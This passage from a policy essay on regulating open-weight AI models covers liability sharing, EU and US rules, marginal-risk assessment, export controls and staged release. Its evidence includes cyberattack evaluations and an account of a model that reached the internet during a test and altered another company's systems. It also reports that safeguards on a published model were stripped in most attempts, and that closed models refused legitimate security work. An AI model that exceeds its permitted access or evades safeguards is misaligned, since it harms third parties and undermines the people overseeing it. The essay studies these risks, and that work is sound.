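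This argument applies to people who earn nothing from a model, but not to a cloud company that rents it out by the hour. It is less convincing for a developer that gives away weights to sell other services. The argument also assumes that victims can find the user or the website, which they often can't.

### Dividing liability among commercial distributors

The law could instead make the businesses that distribute a model liable in proportion to their part in the harm. *The Open Weight Paradox* proposes part of this, with liability for platforms and for firms that deploy modified models. A fuller version would cover anyone who sells access to a model, builds it into a product or hosts it for profit. Unpaid authors would stay exempt unless they were at fault, for example by promoting a model for abuse.

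A court could base each business's share on revenue, which is easy to measure. But a large cloud company would then pay heavily for harm it had no chance to prevent. Basing shares on how much each business knew and what it could have done is fairer, although the legal disputes will take longer.

Suppose a court awards the woman in the example €60,000. It finds the website 70% responsible (€42,000), the cloud company that ran the model after ignoring two complaints 20% (€12,000), and the generator's developer, which left out a cheap safeguard, 10% (€6,000). If the website's owner has disappeared, the woman gets only the other two shares, €18,000.

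European product law usually avoids this by letting the victim claim the full amount from any liable business, which can then try to recover money from the others. Under this rule, the woman gets her €60,000, but the developer might have to pay all of it despite bearing only 10% of the blame. That risk could discourage companies from publishing weights at all.

Legislators can choose a point in between. Texas, for example, generally makes a defendant in an accident case liable for the whole sum only if it bears more than half the responsibility. A lower threshold might suit AI, because the worst offender will often be missing. With a 20% threshold, the woman could recover everything from the cloud company, which had been warned twice and could have stopped. The developer would owe €6,000 at most.

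No such rule helps when a man makes the picture on his own computer with a free model and adapter. Nobody sold him anything, so there is no distributor to sue. The woman can report him to the police if she learns who he is. The only company that could have made the picture harder to produce is the one that trained the generator, and it had to do so before publishing the weights.

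## Choosing the capability level at which the exemption ends

A developer can reliably prevent harm from an open model only before publishing the weights. Exempting the developer from that work does little harm if the model is weak. A mistake does more harm as models improve, so the exemption needs to end at some capability level. The European Union has chosen a level. The US government doesn't seem to have chosen one, but its rules are secret, so outsiders can't be sure.

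### The European limit

The EU exemption for open general-purpose models ends at systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, the Commission decides case by case which models to designate, using criteria in Annex XIII such as benchmark results, the amount of training data and the number of registered users in the EU. The number of registered users is a poor measure of how widely an open model is used, because people can download it without registering.

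A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. But under paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines, it can't rely on safeguards it plans to add, because the model still poses the risk. Letting a provider leave the systemic-risk class by promising safeguards would also free it from the duty to assess and reduce risks, so it wouldn't have to check whether the safeguards work. With an open model, users could also remove most safeguards after release.

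The Act allows providers to publish systemic-risk models, but they must write the full documentation, test the model by attacking it, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Recital 112 stresses early notification for models that a provider plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release. Providers must also protect the weights from theft, but under the Commission's Code of Practice this duty ends when the weights are published, and it doesn't apply to any model less capable than one that people can already download.

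Training compute is a poor measure of capability over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Kimi K2.5, released 18 months later, is a better model, but its estimated training compute is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission can correct this by designating the newer model or changing the threshold, but it may not know that a model deserves designation until the weights have been released.

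Comparing each model with the most advanced ones causes a different problem. A model six months behind the leaders may not count as one of the most advanced, even if it can do things that no model could do a year earlier. A closed competitor's further progress does not make that model less dangerous.

### The American framework

The American review, which reportedly leaves out open models, grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the government would vet the cybersecurity risks of top-tier models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

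Outsiders know the reasons for the exemption only second-hand. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the US loses the technology race to China. They add that open models were not yet as capable as the top American ones, which would be a sensible reason to leave them out of a review of the most capable models.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by the chip maker Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. They opposed a suggestion by some officials to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training them on the outputs of American closed models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to excuse them from a safety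 review.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had put the model on sale. It also planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, version 1.2 would avoid a review that version 1.1 would face, only because Meta chose to distribute it differently, even though both could fail in the same way.

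The exemption is hard to use and to judge because the framework is secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. The government had shown the framework to selected technology companies but had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of those meetings, so the developers who benefit from the exemption may not know its terms. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was still unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

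People outside the government therefore can't tell whether a more capable open model would need a review. In August, officials were considering extending reviews to open models, but none of the accounts includes a capability level that would trigger one. If the government exempted open models because they were weaker, the exemption should end when they catch up. But if the purpose was to help American companies compete, better open models might strengthen the case for keeping it.

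### California and New York

California and New York have no special exemption for open models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model no later than the day they deploy it. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the report is required whether a developer publishes the weights or sells access.

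SB 53 exempts open weights from one requirement, that developers describe how they secure their weights. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private, so an open developer can comply by explaining how it assessed the risks and then publishing anyway.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An open developer might have struggled to meet that standard, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

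Both states' laws probably miss most open models anyway, because the threshold is so high. Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active weights and probably exceeds the EU threshold, would pass the states' threshold only after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or 160 trillion, more than five times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. A law can treat open and closed models identically and still cover hardly any open ones.

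### Marginal risk step by step

Compute thresholds don't measure how much harm a particular release would add, which is what matters most to a regulator. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing this. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a recent experiment by the research group Epoch AI that is a good case to try the method on.

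1. **Identify the threat.** Say who might do what to whom. Here, a criminal attacks people's browsers through a flaw that the browser's developers have already fixed in their public code but not yet delivered to users.

2. **Establish the existing risk.** Ask what the criminal could do without open models. A skilled specialist can study a published fix and work out how to exploit the flaw, but there are few such specialists and their time is expensive.

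3. **Establish the existing defences.** Browsers update themselves automatically, which protects users once the new version arrives.

4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Lee reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, made working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The relevant comparison is with what a specialist, an older open model or a closed model with its safeguards on would achieve for the same money.

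5. **Ask how easily people could defend themselves.** Browser makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and could use the same models to find flaws first.

6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The experiment proves that the model can make the exploits. It doesn't show how many criminals would pay for the computing time, or whether they would do better with some other method.

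The second and fourth steps matter most because they stop a regulator from blaming a model for harm that would have happened without it. The result depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 may add a great deal compared with a specialist, but it adds almost nothing compared with another open model that can do the same for $1,200.

The comparison should also include cost, since a cheaper model lets more people attempt an attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AISI, estimated the cost of one long simulated attack at advertised prices. The attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the Claude models, but a person could run it about 70 times for the same money.

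### What the 2024 advice assumed

Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to several kinds of misuse and found that most existing studies had skipped some of its steps, so those studies could not show how much risk open models added. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because other tools already existed and defenders could use models too. They were more worried about sexual images made without consent, because open image generators had plainly made this abuse easier.

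The US government adopted similar reasoning in July 2024. An executive order from President Biden had required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, to report on the risks of open weights. The agency compared open models with closed models and with other existing technologies, and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever needing restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, test models against indicators of danger, and prepare to act if the results changed.

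This was good advice for the models of the time. It assumed that open models added little to what people could already do, and that the government would have time to react if that changed. The second assumption has held up better than the first. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when Meta published it in July 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. On this measure of general capability, the best open model is about as far behind now as the best one was when NTIA reported.

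But an open model that is two months behind can do far more now than in 2024. Until April 2026, no model, open or closed, had completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the July assessment that NIST published, the open model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. After later tests of K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that openly available models had become more capable while the gap had broadly held.

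Someone also had to carry out NTIA's advice, but President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. British and American testers still examine leading open models, but the American framework, as reported, excludes open models from the only process designed to examine models before release.

### When open models might match GPT-6 Astra

A regulator can use the delay between closed and open models to judge how soon a dangerous ability might become available without safeguards. Researchers estimate this delay by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open model and counting the time between their releases.

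Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the ability measured. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short cyberattack tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only one from nearly seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyberattack abilities at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Estimates for general capability are shorter. Epoch AI calculates an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's figure of 64 days covers only K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

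On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI released the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to the security company MindFort. The table adds each estimated delay to that date, so the dates in its last column are inferences, not forecasts by the researchers.

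| Estimate | What it measures | Delay | When an open model might match GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Cyberattack abilities | 4 to 7 months | Early January to early April 2027 |
| Barry, October | Cyberattack abilities | 6 to 7 months | Early March to early April 2027 |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average for 2026 | 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mid-January 2027 |
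| Raschka, December | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 6 November 2026 |
| Raschka, December | General capability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Late February 2027 |

The earliest date has already passed. K3.1 Pro came out two days before it and did not complete AISI's hardest network, so the delay for cyberattacks seems to be longer than the delay in general capability. AISI's latest comparison suggests about five months, the time between the release of the closed Claude Mythos 5 in June and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Five months after GPT-6 Astra's release is early February 2027. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably plan for some time between January and April.

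The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that two closed models had made that spring. K3.1 Pro largely repeated it, but that doesn't guarantee the next open model will. Moonshot could also decide to keep its next model private, or the Chinese government could tell it to. On the other hand, AISI made little effort to improve the performance of the open models it tested in July, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

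The OpenAI result also has limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An open model that matched them might not be able to break into a well-defended bank, but an attacker could use it to try without anyone monitoring its use.

"Match" also needs a definition. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones less than four months after the first closed model did, but only once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times. For a business that wants reliable help, K3 was far behind. An attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

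1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90.

Repeated attempts on a real network would probably set off alarms, and the simulation didn't penalise that. Even so, a regulator who waits until an open model is as reliable as the best closed one will act too late for some kinds of attack.

The dates also limit which tools a government can use. Four months is enough time for a 30-day review but not for new legislation, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The law therefore has to set the capability level, or give someone the power to set it, before anyone builds a model that exceeds it.

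Developers sometimes allow a little extra time for testing by offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, and the British and American testers published their first results on 23 July. They had only days, and the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only some of their tests. But they published while Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights on schedule.

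### How small additions build up

Marginal risk can mislead a regulator who judges releases one at a time. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best one people can already download. If the regulator approves it on that basis, it becomes the baseline for the next one.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyberattack tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose open models improve at that rate and a new best model is released every month. Each could complete tasks about 16% longer than the one before (2^(1/4.7) ≈ 1.16). A rule that permits any release adding less than 20% would permit all of them, even though after a year the latest model could complete tasks about 5.9 times as long as the first (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9).

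If a regulator always accepts the same reasoning, the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone else. Once one company publishes a dangerous model, the next company can correctly argue that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk. This is fair to the second company, which can't undo what the first did. The January 2025 export rule applied the same reasoning to closed models weaker than the best open one.

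A regulator can avoid the gradual rise by comparing each release with both the current best model and the models available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. The first comparison shows whether stopping the release would help, while the second shows how much more dangerous openly available models have become since that date and whether hospitals or software companies need stronger defences.

### Export controls and published weights

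American export law can restrict a model on a company's servers much more easily than a published model file. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department demanded a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one. According to an article in Lawfare, the department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards.

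The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so foreigners who had just lost access to Anthropic's models could download a Chinese one. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal to the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere.

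That explanation is only partly convincing for open models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyberattack abilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. So foreign users did lose capabilities they couldn't get by downloading an open model, as did American users, because Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone.

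If Anthropic had published the weights of the two models, the department would have had little to license, because American export rules generally do not cover published technology. The January 2025 rule on model weights, which the government removed in November 2026, kept that principle. One reason, according to an article in Just Security, is that supporters of open models had fiercely opposed California's SB 1047 a few months earlier.

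The government could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing model weights. An American developer might then argue that the First Amendment protects weights as speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the amendment protects source code, but the courts have not settled the question for weights. The government could not enforce a licence requirement against a Chinese developer publishing from Beijing.

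This weakness also affects the voluntary testing framework. MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only, because the government could impose export controls on a company that refuses to cooperate. That threat works against a company selling access to a closed model, but it would work much less well against an open developer, who could escape most export controls by publishing the model. If the government extends the framework to open models, it will need another way to make developers take part.

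Controlling distribution might be one option. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has lost control of the weights. MacCarthy suggests using the sites that host models and the cloud companies that run them as chokepoints, and doubts that criminals could easily get a banned model without these services.

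A ban on distributing a dangerous large model would keep it away from most people and most companies, because most people use large models through a cloud company that can stop offering them. It would not keep the model away from a well-funded criminal group. It is harder to stop a customer from renting bare machines and loading a file bought or copied elsewhere. File-sharing networks also spread models without a central host, as happened in 2023 when someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model.

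### Whether open models need a lower threshold

The main argument for a lower threshold is that nobody can undo a release. Suppose testers miss an ability that causes €1 million of damage a month. The developer of a closed model notices and fixes the fault after one month, so the damage totals €1 million. With an open model, criminals keep using their copies for two years, and the damage totals €24 million. To keep the expected damage equal, the chance of such a mistake would have to be 24 times smaller for the open model. A regulator can reduce that chance by testing open models at a lower level of capability, where testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

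A supporter of open models can answer that this release didn't cause all the damage. If another developer would have published an equally dangerous model four months later, the first release brought the harm forward by four months and added only €4 million, which is still four times the closed model's damage, but not 24 times. This reply is weaker if the other developer makes the same excuse, because then neither accepts responsibility for the remaining 20 months.

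An early release also gives defenders less time to repair weaknesses using the best closed systems. Publishing the weights of the most capable model in the world would leave them no time, while publishing a model six months behind it would mostly release capabilities they had been preparing for. This supports a threshold based on how far a model is ahead of other open models, alongside one based on what it can do.

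The most common argument on the other side is that people would switch to foreign models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and wants the US to make safer ones a national priority. If American rules delayed Amazon's Ergo while China's more capable K3.1 Pro stayed online, people who wanted an open model would use K3.1 Pro. Amazon would lose customers, and the rule would prevent little harm.

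That argument would lose force if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, and they might. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology that would include open models. President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI the same month, but he also called for security and control, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals. If a US threshold assumes that Chinese models will always be available, that assumption could soon be wrong. The foreign-model argument also works only while the foreign model is at least as dangerous as the American one, so it can't justify publishing an American model that is well ahead of every Chinese one.

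The argument that defenders need open models is better because it doesn't depend on what China does. A hospital may not be allowed to send its network records to an outside company, and closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found in July while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models. An open model running on the hospital's own machines avoids both problems. But attackers get the same model, and they may benefit sooner. Lee's experiment worked because an attacker needs only one flaw in the days before an update arrives, while the browser's maker has to get the update to every user.

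Both objections are to rules that keep weights private. They are much weaker against a rule that only requires a test, because the hospital still gets the model a month later. And if the testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, the hospitals will want to know before the weights come out, even if a Chinese company is about to publish something similar. A lawmaker can therefore require tests at a fairly low level of capability and reserve any power to stop a release for a much higher one.

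## Drafting an exemption that matches its reasons

The EU exempts every qualifying open model from three duties, and the American framework reportedly exempts open models from its entire review. A drafter could instead consider each duty separately and lift it only where one of the reasons for exempting open models applies. The law would be longer, but a few recent proposals already partly take this approach, including one that a Chinese developer of open models helped write.

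### Lifting duties one by one

The simplest exemption from documentation requirements could read: "A provider need not supply an item of information that anyone can obtain, free of charge, from the published files." The provider of an open-weight model could then omit the architecture and how to build the model into a product. It would still have to document its training methods, data sources and evaluation results, because the weights don't reveal them. A provider that also published its training data and code would have little left to document.

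The EU exemption gives that last provider no extra relief. A university that publishes its whole dataset must still fill in the official summary of it. The university is exempt from only the same three duties as a company that publishes just weights and a short description. Lifting each duty according to what a provider publishes would reward fuller disclosure. Copyright owners might still want a summary, since few can search terabytes of text, but the law could accept a list of sources instead.

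The best argument for a block exemption is that it is easy to understand. A small team can read one sentence and know whether it is exempt. Under an item-by-item rule, the team has to compare its release with a long annex and perhaps pay a lawyer. A regulator could make this easier with a form that lists each item beside a space for the web address where the developer has published it.

A law could excuse foreign developers from appointing an EU representative if they have no paying customers in the EU. This relief should not depend on whether their models are open.

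Critics also object that fixed costs favour large firms, but closed start-ups face the same costs as open ones, so this is a reason to help small developers in general. If documentation costs €10,000, as estimated earlier, it adds about 7% to the budget of the cheapest general-purpose model and about 0.1% to that of a model that costs $9 million to train. A drafter who wants to help small developers should limit the relief to firms below a set size and withhold it from any whose model is dangerously capable.

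### Keeping duties that a developer can meet before release

Losing control of a model once its weights are uploaded can justify exempting the developer from recalling or monitoring other people's copies, but not from duties it could have performed before the upload.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same principle. It came out in November, and its contributors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They went through an earlier framework for advanced AI and looked for measures that assume the developer still controls access, such as identity checks on users, filters on a hosted service and oversight of where people use the model. The new framework relies more on measures that take effect before release, such as filtering the training data, and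 on action by other organisations afterwards. A legislator could go through an existing AI law in the same way.

A supporter of open models could object that developers can do nearly all paperwork before release, so under this principle the exemption would cover almost nothing. That is true if loss of control is the only reason for the exemption. But transparency and innovation can still justify waiving some paperwork, and the rest can be short. A few pages would be enough to record the compute estimate, the data sources and the tests, including those the model failed. The developer could keep the record private unless an authority asked for it. The record would at least give the developer evidence that it was entitled to the exemption.

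### Deciding which models need tests on modified copies

People can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, so a safety test has to include modified copies. Requiring such tests for every model would be wasteful, and the law needs a level of capability at which they begin. Tse and colleagues suggest judging the risk of a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people will use the model and who oversees them. With open weights this could be a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
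- Threat source: who or what might cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users, so the hardest step has to be done only once.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned it, which may be much more than it does as released.
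- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm, for example through quick software updates or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Open models should therefore become unacceptable at a lower capability than closed ones, because more people can modify them and fewer can supervise their use. An unacceptable release might become acceptable once defences improve.

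The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow reports of the model's effects. In the yellow zone, it should limit or stage the release, and the developer and the hosting platforms have to take precautions. In the red zone, it suspends the release and re-evaluates the model. If testers discover that a published model belongs in the red zone, other organisations have to limit the harm, because nobody can withdraw the weights.

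The most useful detail for a drafter is that the green zone requires the risk to be acceptable for both the original model and uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions of it. A refusal rate measured on the original could never show that a model meets this condition.

The four dimensions are harder to turn into law, because the framework calls for an overall judgement and gives no formula for combining them. A company's safety committee can work that way, but a developer facing a fine needs to know in advance what counts as too dangerous, and two regulators could read the same test results differently. A statute could instead name particular abilities, such as breaking into a specified simulated network for less than $1,000 after modification. The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release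 increases that risk.

Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models well below the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and outside audits for those that exceed them. This would spare most small developers the heavier checks. But the checks a model faced would depend on what closed competitors had released, so a drafter should combine the comparison with a fixed list of dangerous abilities.

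The law should also specify when a developer has to test again. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvements came from later training. On a test of exploiting software flaws, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Z.ai says this ability "developed faster than we expected". A rule based only on the first, longest stage of training would have missed the change. The framework would require new tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release.

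Fixed costs are a fair objection here too, because a full set of tampering tests could cost a small developer more than all its paperwork. A quick screening test would show that most small models don't need the full set. The government could pay to test the rest. The British and American institutes already use public money to test leading open models.

### Allowing staged release or requiring it

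Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to the framework Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and a hosted service followed, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added the two weeks specifically because of the model's cyber abilities, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported. A Concordia AI researcher told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

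The delay did not cover the whole model family. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August, before the two weeks were over, that Z.ai had published the smaller Flash model. Anyone drafting a rule would have to specify which members of a family it covers.

The two weeks may also have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. For GLM-5.2, it had finished 22 days after release. A two-week delay is therefore probably too short for a government assessment, while 30 days would be enough if the testers received the model on the first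 day.

Each stage of a release also needs a condition for ending it. A model that is too dangerous to publish today will still be too dangerous in two weeks, unless tests have shown otherwise or defenders have used the time to fix the flaws it can exploit. The framework lists ways of limiting a yellow-zone release but sets no measurable condition for moving from one to the next. A statute could let the developer publish when testers have found none of the listed abilities, or when software makers have had a fixed period to repair the flaws the testers found.

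Özcan and colleagues propose access tiers that could last indefinitely. Most models would stay open to everyone. For a model above a safety threshold that still had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as medical researchers apply for data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could use the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

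This would preserve much of the research that needs weights, but every download creates another copy that someone could leak, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that vetting and sandboxes need ongoing funding and staff. Large companies can afford these more easily than universities can, so a public body might have to run a shared version.

Developers know their models and can choose a suitable delay, which is the argument for allowing staged release rather than requiring it. Even allowing it would take a change to the EU rules. If a developer sells hosted access before publishing the weights, its model is on the market but doesn't yet qualify for the exemption, so the developer owes the full documentation during the delay, even though the delay is a precaution. The law could treat the model as exempt from the start if the developer publishes the weights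 within, say, 60 days.

The argument for requiring a delay is that a careful developer who delays voluntarily loses customers. A compulsory delay would be hard to justify for ordinary models, but once a model is above the level where tests on modified copies are required, its developer has to wait for the results anyway.

In the United States, a compulsory delay might conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech. Those protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could review films before their release only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to stop a film and carried the burden of proof. A rule on weights could let the developer publish after 30 days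 unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend the delay. A duty to run tests and report the results would be easier to defend than a licence, although a developer might still object that the government was compelling it to speak.

### Whether restrictions push people out of sight

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that when a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to channels that are harder to see. Its evidence comes from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled AI chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned.

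Neither example involves a ban on weights, which would probably be even easier to evade than restrictions on chips, because anyone can copy a file but smugglers have to move chips physically. The survey is closer to the likely problem, which is that a security analyst who can't get a model officially may download an altered copy from an unknown source. That copy may have worse flaws than missing safeguards.

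The objection is strong against a permanent ban but fairly weak against a 30-day wait, because few people would seek out a stolen copy of something they could legally have a month later. Drafters can weaken it further by requiring hosted access for legitimate users during the wait. The essay itself predicts that supervised alternatives would keep more people in channels authorities can audit, though some would still evade them.

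### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Large companies gain little from being spared a few weeks of paperwork. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, would offer them protection from antitrust law, which they want more. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models and distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. In return, a laboratory that claimed the protection would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

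The think tank argues that businesses choose Chinese models because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so businesses can't plan around them. Regular releases would let many cloud companies offer the same American model and compete on price. The proposal also rightly puts the safety evaluation before publication, so a laboratory can't skip it by choosing to release a model openly.

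Under a fixed schedule, if a company has promised a model by March and evaluators find a serious fault in February, everyone involved will be under pressure to call the fault minor. The law should let a company keep its antitrust protection when a model fails evaluation, as long as it releases a weaker one instead. Otherwise the company would lose that protection for being honest about a dangerous model.

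Antitrust protection also carries a risk, because companies that are allowed to discuss security together could end up discussing prices or release dates. The trade also doesn't help a university or a small start-up, which has no use for the protection, so it could supplement an exemption for small developers but not replace one.

### Giving hosting platforms limited duties

Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms and the firms that deploy models as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring once the weights are public. A law could require a download site such as Hugging Face to handle complaints and keep records of uploaders. It could also require the site to make uploaders name any model theirs is based on, which would help authorities trace modified copies of a dangerous model.

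The site could also check who downloads the few models on an official list. Doing this for every model would create a record of what millions of people read and study, and would drive many of them to other sites.

Regulators can reasonably place heavier duties on cloud companies, which have more control and earn money from each use. Z.ai has tried something similar in its licence for GLM-5.3, which, according to IT之家, requires a security review of any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer the model as a service. This condition covers the largest cloud companies but not a small host that accepts anonymous customers, even though the small host may be the greater risk.

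A licence term that imposes this duty on cloud companies could also endanger the developer's exemption under EU law, because it resembles both the safety terms that the Commission allows in an open licence and the commercial thresholds that the Commission rejects. If the law itself put the duty on cloud companies, developers wouldn't have to write it into their licences.

### Setting a date and a trigger for review

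An exemption written for today's models will soon cover much more capable ones. A drafter can make the exemption expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, or can require a review when a specified event occurs.

A fixed review date is easy to understand, but it may come too late or when nothing has changed. A review triggered by an event avoids this, but companies will argue about whether the event has occurred. It makes sense to use both, for example a review every 18 months and another within 60 days of government testers finding that an open model has one of the listed abilities. The regulator would also need the power to change the capability level.

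Developers plan training runs many months ahead, so they need to know the rules in advance. A rule change should therefore apply only to models released after a notice period, unless testers have found a serious danger.

The review should also be able to relax the rules. If browser makers begin to deliver fixes within hours, an open model that finds flaws in those fixes becomes less dangerous, and the regulator could raise the threshold for testing. The review should also examine the duties that the exemption lifts. If authorities never ask closed developers for a particular document, that is a good reason to stop requiring it from anyone.

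### Three models under the same rules

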